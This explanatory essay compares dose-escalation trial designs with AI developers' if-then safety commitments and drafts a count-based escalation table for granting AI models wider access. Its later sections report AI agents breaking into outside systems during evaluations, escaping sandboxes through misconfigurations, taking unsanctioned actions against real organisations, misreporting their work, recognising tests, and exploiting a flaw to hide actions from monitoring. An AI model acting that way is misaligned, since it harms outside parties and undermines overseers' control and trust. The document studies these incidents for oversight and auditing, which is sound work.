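A cohort of three can have 0, 1, 2 or 3 DLTs, so the number of sequences quadruples with each cohort. The third column below shows the cumulative number of decisions, and the last shows the number of cells in a BOIN table for the same number of patients.

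| Cohorts of three | Sequences of results | Decisions to list in the tree | Cells in a BOIN table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 20 | 11 |
| 3 | 64 | 84 | 21 |
| 4 | 256 | 340 | 34 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1,398,100 | 175 |

These are upper limits on the size of the tree, because some trials stop early and different orders of the same results can lead to the same decision. Dropouts raise these limits. If any number of patients in a cohort may be unevaluable, each cohort has ten possible results, and three cohorts have 1,000 possible sequences.

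A committee could read the tree for three cohorts in an afternoon. The tree for a 30-patient trial contains 1.4 million decisions, which a computer can list easily, but only a computer could check them all. A model therefore allows as firm a commitment as a table, but people can directly inspect only its early decisions.

One solution is to print the tree a little at a time. *Implementing the EffTox dose-finding design in the Matchpoint trial* describes how investigators used pathways at their dose-selection meetings to see which results in the next cohort would change the dose or stop the trial. Their model, EffTox, includes benefit as well as toxicity, so each patient can have a response, toxicity, both or neither, and a cohort of three has 20 possible results.

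In the paper's worked case, all three patients in the first cohort have toxicity without a response at dose 3, and the second cohort receives dose 2. Of the 20 possible results in that second cohort, 16 lead to dose 1 and three stop the trial. In the remaining one, none of the three patients has a response or toxicity, and the next cohort goes back to dose 3, where every patient so far has had toxicity. BOIN's usual elimination rule with a 30% target would have closed that dose permanently. The paper acknowledges that EffTox's decisions can seem counter-intuitive. Clinicians can use the list to object before the trial reaches such a decision.

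Investigators can also use pathways to choose a model's settings. In *TRAFIC*, a rheumatoid arthritis trial, the investigators chose the settings by simulation, then adjusted the candidate designs after examining the pathways.

A printed decision tree can leave investigators a choice of next dose. *Practical implementation of the partial ordering continual reassessment method* describes a trial of drug combinations and schedules whose investigators received a tree for the first three cohorts. The first version gave one regimen for each set of results. A later version listed every regimen that was admissible under the model, so the investigators could choose among them.

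### Checking every possible trial

Norris and Triska (2024), in *An Executable Specification of Oncology Dose-Escalation Protocols with Prolog*, went further and wrote a whole protocol, 3+3, as a program that a computer can search exhaustively. They used Prolog, a logic programming language in which a programmer states conditions and the computer finds every case that satisfies them.

Their program specifies which results would make clinicians regret a decision, rather than listing the steps of 3+3. For example, they would regret escalating from a dose where more than one patient in six has had a DLT. At each point, the trial takes the first of these decisions that can't lead to regret: escalate, stay at the same dose, or de-escalate. If none is possible, it stops and recommends a dose.

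For a trial with two doses, the program finds 46 possible paths, and Norris and Triska print them all. Six end by recommending dose 2, 21 recommend dose 1 and 19 recommend neither. Given assumed true DLT rates, the probability of each path can be calculated exactly, whereas a simulation would only estimate it. With rates of 10% and 30%, the six paths to dose 2 have a total probability of 38.1%.

Norris and Triska also searched all trials with up to eight doses for any that recommended a dose at or above one where two or more patients had had a DLT. The search took just under ten minutes and found none. This is stronger evidence than finding none in 10,000 simulations, which could miss a rare path. Writing the program also showed that the standard description of 3+3 is incomplete. It calls for escalation after 1 DLT in 6 patients, but this is correct only if the next dose hasn't already been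 tried.

The search proves that the rules never lead to the stated fault, but not that two DLTs is the right limit or that clinicians counted the DLTs correctly. It also covers only 3+3, with at most six patients at a dose. BOIN's entries are comparisons of whole numbers, so a programmer could write them the same way, but a 30-patient trial would have far more paths. The CRM would be harder because each decision requires an integral over α. *Dose-Escalation Trial Protocols that Extend Naturally to Admit Titration* (2025) extends this work to protocols with titration and rolling enrolment.

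### One framework, different priors

Tables and models appear to differ more in their use than in their mathematics. *A Unified Decision Framework for Phase I Dose-Finding Designs* builds several designs from the same parts. It gives each possible answer ("too low", "on target" or "too high") the same prior probability and weights every wrong answer equally, as in the earlier derivations of mTPI and BOIN.

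The designs differ in whether each answer covers an interval of rates, as in mTPI, or a single rate, as in BOIN (18%, 30% and 42% for a 30% target). The cumulative cohort design also uses three single rates, and its boundaries of 0.20 and 0.40 imply that these are about 12%, 30% and 51%. Its "stay" range is wider than BOIN's because its alternatives are further from the target.

The CRM fits the framework less well. The framework includes a modified version, Int-CRM, which keeps the CRM's curve but gives each dose an equal prior probability of being the MTD and picks the dose with the highest posterior probability. The original CRM picks the dose whose estimated toxicity rate is closest to the target.

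The two rules can recommend different doses from the same posterior. In the three-curve example, suppose that no patient at doses 1 or 2 has a DLT and one of three at dose 3 does. The mild curve then has a probability of 51%, so dose 4 is most likely to be the MTD and Int-CRM's basic rule would escalate. The estimated rate at dose 3 is 28%, so the original rule would stay at dose 3.

Int-CRM would not in fact escalate here, because the framework paper adds a rule against raising the dose when the latest cohort's DLT rate is above the target. Int-CRM also closes toxic doses with the same kind of calculation as BOIN, based only on the patients at each dose. So even this full model uses simple rules for some safety decisions.

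The difference in priors is substantial because it determines whether information passes between doses. The CRM's prior allows only curves from one family, so results at one dose inform the estimates at others. The interval designs give each dose a separate prior, which prevents this. The framework paper acknowledges that separate priors are unrealistic, but argues that they do little harm to performance because safety restrictions, such as the ban on skipping doses, already limit which doses a trial can move to. Both the framework and BOIN's own calculation address only the next cohort's dose.

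### The case against ignoring other doses

*A hybrid design for dose‐finding oncology clinical trials* argues that designs such as BOIN and mTPI waste knowledge about the drug by treating each dose separately. Its main example is a real antibody trial in which the MTD was the highest dose expected to cause DLTs in fewer than 33% of patients. Doses 1 to 4 had no DLTs in six patients, dose 5 had DLTs in 1 of 5 patients, and dose 6 in 2 of 6. BOIN and mTPI would both stay at dose 6. A logistic curve fitted to all the doses gave an estimated DLT rate of 35.5% at dose 6, which led to a recommendation of an intermediate dose between 5 and 6, with an estimated rate of 32%.

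The paper describes dose 6 as too toxic, but the evidence is weak. The estimate is 2.5 percentage points above the limit and comes from 17 patients, three of whom had a DLT. Under BOIN, a "stay" entry would also mean treating more patients at dose 6 before making a final choice. The example does show that a curve can recommend a dose the investigators hadn't planned, which a table can't do.

The paper wrongly criticizes the keyboard design for staying at the same dose after 3 DLTs in 6 patients when the target is 30%, the target key runs from 0.27 to 0.33 and the prior is very weak. In that case the posterior peaks at 0.50, so the strongest key runs from 0.45 to 0.51, above the target key, and the design lowers the dose.

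A second criticism concerns coherence. *Incorporating Individual and Collective Ethics into Phase I Cancer Trial Designs* (2011) sets out Ying Kuen Cheung's principle that the next patient should not get a higher dose if the current patient has just had a DLT, or a lower dose if the current patient has not. The CRM satisfies this principle, although one two-stage version does not. With a single-parameter curve, a new DLT raises the estimated rate at every dose, so the dose closest to the target can't move up.

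BOIN can break this principle. In the earlier example, it returns to a toxic dose after 2 DLTs in 9 patients, although one of the latest three had a DLT. Suppose those nine patients were at dose 2, and that DLTs occurred in 0 of 3 patients at dose 1 and 2 of 3 at dose 3. The three-curve model estimates a DLT rate of 23% at dose 2 and 38% at dose 3, and keeps the next cohort at dose 2.

Liu and Yuan prefer to count all the patients at a dose, which answers the objection about the most recent DLT. But if more data is better, the two DLTs at dose 3 should count as well, and BOIN's rule for returning to that dose doesn't use them. Investigators who dislike this could borrow Int-CRM's rule and forbid escalation when the latest cohort's DLT rate is above the target. They would need only one more number than the table requires, although the statistician would have to simulate the trial again with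 the added rule.

Ji and Yang are right that moving one dose at a time recovers some of the lost information, but much of the detail is still missing. Both trials in the first example passed dose 2, but one had no DLTs in six patients at the lower doses and the other had two in twelve. The better reply is that the CRM and the interval designs choose the MTD about equally often in most simulations, so the lost detail seems to matter less on average than in a chosen example.

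### Combining a table with a model

The hybrid design is meant to keep the table readable while using data from all doses. It adds a rule to mTPI that lowers the dose whenever there is more than a 75% probability that the current dose is above the equivalence interval. This corrects the entry for 3 DLTs in 6 patients, where the probability is 80%. The investigators then fit a logistic curve to all the data. If the table entry is "stay" but the curve puts the current dose above the target, the dose goes down. If the entry is "escalate" but the curve puts the next dose above the target, the trial uses an intermediate dose. An auditor therefore needs both the table and the curve to check each decision.

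*Improving Maximum Tolerated Dose Selection in Model‐Assisted Designs for Phase I Trials* (Wakayama, Momozaki and Ando, 2025) uses BOIN's table for every dose decision during the trial. After the last patient, it chooses the MTD with a Bayesian dose-response curve instead of isotonic regression. Patients receive the same treatment under both methods, so any difference in the chosen MTD comes from the final analysis.

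The simulations included 1,000 trials in each of eight scenarios. Each trial had six doses, 36 patients and a target toxicity rate of 30%. The table below compares isotonic regression with a logistic curve. "Too toxic" means the method selected a dose above the true MTD.

| Scenario | True MTD | Correct, isotonic | Correct, logistic | Too toxic, isotonic | Too toxic, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
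| 1 | Dose 4 | 33.8% | 39.5% | 28.0% | 24.9% |
| 2 | Dose 6 | 50.7% | 51.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | Dose 5 | 56.7% | 54.6% | 8.8% | 10.5% |
| 4 | Dose 2 | 46.8% | 55.5% | 32.5% | 35.8% |
| 5 | Dose 3 | 51.0% | 57.9% | 16.6% | 18.1% |
| 6 | Dose 4 | 49.4% | 55.5% | 21.5% | 19.4% |
| 7 | Dose 2 | 61.9% | 73.1% | 18.0% | 24.7% |
| 8 | Dose 3 | 52.7% | 60.1% | 14.6% | 15.8% |

The average correct selection rate rises from 50.4% to 56.0%, a large gain for a change that requires no extra patients. The average gain is 7.9 percentage points in scenarios 5 to 8, whose rates come from the same family of models that the method uses, and 3.3 points in scenarios 1 to 4, which Wakayama and colleagues designed to fit the model badly.

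Part of the gain comes from the prior, which gives the lowest dose only a 5% chance of a DLT rate above 30%. In scenario 7, isotonic regression selected dose 1 in 20% of trials and the logistic curve in 2%. Most of the trials that no longer selected dose 1 selected the correct dose, but more than a third selected a dose that was too toxic. This kind of prior could do the most harm when dose 1 is the MTD, which is not the case in any of the eight scenarios.

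The logistic curve also selected overly toxic doses more often than isotonic regression in five of the eight scenarios, but Wakayama and colleagues still recommend it as the best balance. The log–log curve, which they also tested, had nearly the same average accuracy (55.3%) and selected overly toxic doses in 13.5% of trials, compared with 17.5% for isotonic regression. It did poorly in scenario 2, where it found the MTD only 43.7% of the time because the MTD was the highest dose. Investigators who worry most about overdosing might prefer the log–log curve.

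The method also needs a reference dose. Moving it from dose 3 to dose 6 lowers the logistic curve's correct selection rate from 51.6% to 43.6% in scenario 2 and raises it from 54.6% to 60.4% in scenario 3. The protocol has to fix both the curve and the reference dose before the trial, because investigators who could choose either one after seeing the results could sometimes choose the MTD too, even if every dose decision had followed the table.

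## How AI developers' if-then commitments decide whether to go on

An AI developer faces a similar problem when it moves a model from one stage of training or release to the next. It must judge from limited evidence whether the next step is safe, and has a commercial reason to conclude that it is. Since 2023, several developers have published if-then commitments. As with a trial protocol, how firmly such a commitment binds the developer depends on which decisions it made before seeing the results and which it made afterwards.

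### The form of the promise

Under an if-then commitment, a model with capability X requires protections Y, and the developer will delay release or further development until those protections are in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gives this formula in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) and repeated it in a second Carnegie paper in December 2024.

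His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The "if" is a tripwire capability, reached when the model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The "then" is that the developer may release the model only in ways that reliably keep a determined user from getting such advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do both should neither release the model nor keep a copy.

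Karnofsky makes some of this more precise in footnotes. The malicious person would probably have a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A "substantial chance" might be anything above 10%. He leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic. The tripwire combines an event with a limit on its probability, much as a dose-escalation trial combines a DLT definition with a target toxicity rate. Investigators can observe DLTs, but nobody can run the experiment that would measure the tripwire's probability, because it would mean asking novices to build and release a weapon.

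Testers therefore use substitutes. They can give novices the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless stand-in for the weapon, or pair novices with a human expert to learn where advice helps most. Most often they ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. Those questions are easier than the real task, so a model can score well without having reached the tripwire, although a poor score suggests that it is far away. A model may also do better with different prompts or extra tools, or do well only because it has memorised similar problems. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by acting when tests show that the tripwire is near, but someone still has to decide what counts as near.

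The "then" leaves as much to judgement as the "if", because "reliably fail" and "highly unlikely" have no numbers. For the release condition, Karnofsky suggests a red team, a group that tries to defeat the safeguards and approves them only if it can't. The result depends on the team's skill and how long it spends trying. The storage condition is easier to specify, because the research organisation RAND has published guidelines on the security needed against different kinds of attacker, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them.

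### Numbers fixed in advance

The firmest thresholds in AI policy are for compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, although it can contest the presumption. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit both laws. It applies the framework to models that either law covers.

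An auditor with access to the training records can check a compute total much as a trial auditor counts patients. But the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold only determines which models need further assessment, not whether training may continue. Compute is also an imperfect guide to capability because, as Karnofsky points out, a model can gain abilities from improvements made after its main training.

Early company policies used compute to schedule tests. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, called for new tests after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that adjusts for better training methods. OpenAI's draft framework that December called for tests at least every time effective compute doubled, according to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*.

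*A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* favours testing at every doubling of compute over testing at every fourfold increase. It cites research in which in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. A dangerous change might therefore take only a threefold increase. Testing at every doubling would guarantee at least one test during such a change, whereas with fourfold intervals one test could come just before the change and the next just after it.

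OpenAI adopted a rule in 2026 that does prescribe an action, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A monitoring system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If the alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. For models at least as capable as OpenAI's earlier Sol, the rule covers all reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) and tests that involve tools.

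This rule specifies what to do when the evidence is unclear. A BOIN trial with 1 DLT in 3 patients stays at the same dose and collects more data, whereas OpenAI's staff should stop an activity that they can't clear by the deadline. The deadline is easy to check, but the people on duty still decide what counts as a "critical" boundary or a false alarm.

### Grades with a fixed consequence

OpenAI's 2023 framework came closer to a decision table. OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four risk categories, both before and after adding safeguards. Karnofsky quotes the rules that followed from the rating after safeguards:

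| Rating after safeguards | Release the model? | Develop it further? |
|---|---|---|
| Low or medium | Yes | Yes |
| High | No | Yes |
| Critical | No | No |

These consequences are as definite as BOIN's, but they depend on a grade that OpenAI's own staff assign rather than on a count. The Straits Times' *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse CEO decisions* reported in December 2023 that executives then decide on release and the board can reverse their decision. Anyone who wanted to release a model rated "high" could stay within the rule by persuading the graders that the safeguards lowered its rating to "medium".

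Google DeepMind specified less in advance. Its framework listed dangerous capability levels and possible protections, but in 2024 it didn't say which protections went with which level. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025) quotes a later rule that leaves the decision to the company's governance councils, which review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote its *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* as a template for developers whose models are behind the most advanced ones. The template arranges its thresholds in stages, from general capability through "pre-hazard" levels to hazardous ones, and starts with cheap preliminary tests. This gives a developer an ordered series of steps, like those in a dose-escalation trial, although METR calls many of the details placeholders. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier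 AI Safety Policies* found that the policies it compared set conditions for halting when protections are inadequate, but someone has to judge each time whether they are.

These policies tie actions to a grade, an alert or a stage, and people determine when a model has reached it. None of the policies, as their authors and reviewers describe them, assigns a graded decision to every possible count of test results.

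### Written arguments before training continues

A developer can promise to make a safety case instead of setting a threshold. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. A safety case can account for risks that nobody foresaw when writing the rules, but two competent reviewers can disagree about the same one.

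OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not internal or external release.

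According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's guidelines, several senior people review the safety case, including a research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the affected run should pause automatically. The Indian Express adds that developers should track whether models recognise when someone is testing them, and set "specific blocking thresholds", but it gives no number. Such a threshold could work like a table entry, since testers could count the tests that a model recognised and stop above a fixed number.

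In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy, welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would like the board and technical staff to have a veto too, so that approval doesn't rest with one level of management. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempted violation as an incident even if the safeguards stopped it or the model gave up. As with a DLT, the definition determines what gets counted. Under a narrower definition, a model that tried to escape ten times and failed each time would have no recorded incidents.

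OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes the company's wider process. A model moves from sandboxed research to use by employees and then to public release, and each move requires a safety review. As in a dose-escalation trial, each stage exposes more people or systems to possible harm. Reviewers judge whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. OpenAI says its internal safety group "may" review these determinations, so this second review appears to be optional.

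### Anthropic gives up its pledge to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy defined AI safety levels, each with stricter protections than the last, that applied once a model reached certain capabilities. The company promised to pause release and development as needed to keep its protections ahead of its models' capabilities. The policy fixed the consequences in advance, but the company's own evaluators had to judge when a model had reached a level.

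Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead relies on a safety roadmap and risk reports, some with external review, and has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

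Anthropic gave two main reasons, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. First, catastrophic risk depends on what every leading developer does, so if Anthropic slowed down alone, less careful companies might take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Second, the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly protections or even a pause.

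A required pause does give a developer an incentive to find that its model hasn't crossed the threshold, much as an investigator may be tempted to rule a patient unevaluable. Anthropic removed the pause, but it could instead have kept it and asked someone with no stake in the answer to decide when a model had crossed the threshold. That wouldn't have addressed its concern about competitors, which is the stronger argument for the change.

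Karnofsky, who led work on the new version, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had always said that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. He had suggested this sort of escape clause in his 2024 paper. He conceded that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself.

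Anthropic's staff seem to have encouraged that impression. In a comment on the post, one reader wrote that almost every Anthropic employee they had discussed the policy with had called it an explicit commitment that they should hold the company to. The reader made an exception for Karnofsky, whose comments had seemed consistent. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI developers, as saying he had been right to call the policy empty, along with a reply asking where he had said so beforehand.

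Karnofsky is right about the text, but the critics are right that outsiders lost some assurance. A promise that a company can withdraw on its own still helps its staff plan which protections to build and by when, but it gives competitors and regulators little to rely on. Investigators in a trial can also amend the decision table, but an ethics committee reviews the amendment before more patients enrol. Anthropic needed no such approval to change its policy. Version 3.1 took effect on 2 April, five weeks after version 3.0, and Anthropic updated the policy page again on 26 May.

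A threshold that nobody wrote down is even easier to move. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* describes a commitment someone might have written in 2020 to pause if an AI model behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developer's aims. The post argues that models have since done these things or come close, so companies should pause as if they had made that commitment. This is a weak case that companies are obliged to pause, because the author chose the triggers in hindsight. It is a better argument for writing triggers early, since behaviour that would have alarmed people in 2020 can seem normal by the time a model shows it.

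### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI kept its capability levels and had to apply them to its GPT-6 Astra model in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. On 7 August, Reuters reported that OpenAI "cannot rule out" that the unreleased Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had defined that level in advance, but it had to decide at the time whether preliminary evidence was enough to act on. It chose caution and extended its monitoring and 30-minute rule to all use of Astra with tools.

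Later that month OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security reported that it kept its largest planned run on hold while it checked its safeguards and gathered "more evidence of alignment". The run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). OpenAI didn't say how much evidence would be enough, so outsiders had no published standard against which to check its decision.

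On 1 September OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, with wider access to follow. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

Under the 2023 table, OpenAI could have released a model with a Critical rating only if its safeguards had lowered the rating by two grades, to medium. OpenAI has since revised the framework, so that table doesn't show whether the release broke a rule. Naming the level did not prevent the release, because OpenAI judged that restricted access and refusals were enough protection. That judgement may well have been right, but OpenAI made it itself, after it had seen the model's capabilities and prepared the launch.

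The sequence repeated within weeks. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The company set teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and barred internet access during training. OpenAI said on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, The Straits Times, 2026).

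OpenAI also scrapped the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra at being honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and at asking permission before pushing ahead with tasks. OpenAI could turn these comparisons into a rule by refusing to release any model that scores worse than its predecessor by more than a stated margin.

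The episode is evidence that discretion does not always favour release. OpenAI withheld a finished model to its own disadvantage, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the decision as normal business. But because the decision was discretionary, nobody outside the company can tell whether it would do the same if a rival had a better model on sale.

### New limits proposed in November

On 30 November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed firmer rules for the whole industry. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for legislation, including risk assessments, independent testing and "speed limits" on using AI to build better AI. *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* (Gupta) reports that Amodei wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help develop its successor.

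Anyone who knows the dates can check whether a developer has observed a waiting period, and a favourable test result would not shorten it. Its weakness is that it lasts just as long whether the model looks safe or alarming. Legislators would also have to define when training ends and what counts as helping. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself, according to the Greek news report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (InfoCom, 2026). That is less than a quarter of the shorter period Amodei wants in law.

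Amodei's fifth principle is closer to an if-then commitment: the law would let the authorities block training or use of a model if its capabilities exceeded certain limits without matching progress on safety. Anthropic had meanwhile postponed the first phase of training its next frontier model from November to January, to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. No binding pledge or published threshold required the delay, and Amodei said that no security incident had caused it.

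In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor the model reliably. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) traces the idea to an essay published eight days earlier by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

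They would base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity is a single number that rises or falls steadily, which would suit an ordered scale, but it has serious drawbacks as a shared limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) summarises a TechCrunch report in which Pachocki accepts that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its published values with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

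The proposal doesn't give a value for any threshold, and it leaves enforcement open. Altman and Brockman write that interpreting the standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment". Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027. That body could set the threshold values before any company knows how its next model will score.

### What an auditor could check

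An auditor of an AI developer has less to check against than a trial auditor, who has a decision table and a list of patients. California's act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation. An auditor could check whether a company kept to a fixed interval between tests or had a named person approve each run. If the framework only requires "adequate" safeguards, the auditor can confirm that the company judged them adequate, but would have to repeat the assessment to determine whether they were.

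OpenAI's guidelines for training would give an auditor several definite things to look for:

- a safety case dated before the training run continued
- an approval from every reviewer who held a veto
- an automatic pause after each high-priority alert that nobody acknowledged in time.

For the last of these, the auditor would need a complete record of what the models did. OpenAI recommends keeping the transcripts in write-once storage so that nobody can edit them later.

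More outsiders are gaining this kind of access. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy has rules for how external reviewers of its risk reports are selected and what they may see. The company also now works with embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's. In September, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that provides for an external auditor, the Associated Press reported. Because the accord is voluntary, each company can stop cooperating, which is one reason Amodei wants the requirements in law.

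METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had such access in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes when they reported on 22 October. Until someone does, an auditor could match every recorded alert to a pause even though hundreds of actions were missing from the log.

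## Drafting an escalation table for an AI scaling step

The developers' policies contain no decision table based on counts, so the tables below are an exercise. No developer, evaluator or regulator has proposed them, and their settings are only a starting point for argument.

### Naming the parts

An AI developer would need an equivalent for each part of a trial protocol.

| In a dose-escalation trial | In the drafted table |
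|---|---|
| Dose level | A level of access: closed sandbox, monitored internet access, use by selected customers, general release |
| Patient | One evaluation run, in which one fixed version of the model works on one task in a fresh environment |
| DLT | An unsanctioned action, meaning any action outside the written scope of the task that affects a person or system outside the test |
| Target rate φ | 5% of runs |
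| Escalate | Move the model to the next level of access |
| Stay | Keep the current access and run more tests |
| De-escalate | Return to the previous level, fix the problem and test the new version |

A run counts once no matter how many unsanctioned actions it contains, just as a patient with three DLTs counts once. If the developer retrains the model, x and n go back to zero, because the new version is in effect a new drug.

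Each level has to change what the model can do as well as how many people use it, because BOIN assumes that the event becomes more probable at higher levels. Internet access gives a model more ways to overstep, but doubling the number of customers would double the number of unsanctioned actions without changing the rate per run.

With BOIN's default settings, a 5% target gives a φ1 of 3%, a φ2 of 7%, and escalation and de-escalation boundaries of 0.0392 and 0.0595. The last row below applies the elimination rule with its usual 95% cutoff.

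| Runs at the current level (n) | 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 | 122 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate if the number with an unsanctioned action (x) is at most | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Stay if x is | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 or 5 | 5 to 7 |
| De-escalate if x is at least | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Also close the level if x is at least | 3 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 10 |

### Ten runs in 122

The last column matches a real evaluation. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the institute's test of seven models on cybersecurity tasks. In 10 of the 122 runs (8.2%), an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations, so the entry is "de-escalate". The level also closes, but only just, because the probability that the true rate is above 5% is 95.5%. With nine such runs, it would have been 91%.

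This is a weak answer because the 122 runs come from several models. AISI counted 19 separate actions and attributed 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the remaining nine runs must have been Mythos 5's.

| Model | Runs | With an unsanctioned action | Rate | Entry at a 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | De-escalate and close |
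| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | Escalate |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | Escalate |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | De-escalate and close |

Pooling the seven models is like giving patients seven different drugs and adding up the DLTs. The pooled entry is too harsh for six of the models and understates the problem with Mythos 5. The separate entries aren't reliable either. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07% to 14.9%, and under a uniform prior its true rate has a 46% probability of being above the target.

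The test conditions also differed from any planned release. AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse to measure what the models could do without them. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear unsolvable within the rules. AISI warns that it can't yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The count might justify restricting unfiltered models in tests, but it doesn't give a rate for the versions customers use.

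The choice of denominator matters just as much. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cyber evaluation runs and found three in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. That rate, 0.002%, is nearly 4,000 times lower than 10 in 122. But the environments were supposed to be sealed, and the models got out through a misconfiguration. If most of the runs had no route to the internet, the event could not have happened in them, and they shouldn't count towards n.

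### What breaks at a 1% target

A 5% target is far too high for a widely used product because it would allow 50,000 unsanctioned actions in a million runs. With a 1% target, BOIN's boundaries are 0.0078 and 0.0119, and the table no longer makes sense.

If the first three runs are clean, the observed rate is 0 and the entry is "escalate", as it would be after a single clean run. But a model with a true rate of 10%, ten times the target, produces three clean runs 73% of the time.

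The elimination rule fails in the opposite direction. After three clean runs, the probability that the true rate is above 1% is 0.99⁴, or 0.961, which is high enough to close the level. The developer would have to widen access and close the level on the same evidence. This happens because the uniform prior puts 99% of its weight above 1%. After five clean runs the level would stay open, but one unsanctioned action in the first 34 runs would still close it.

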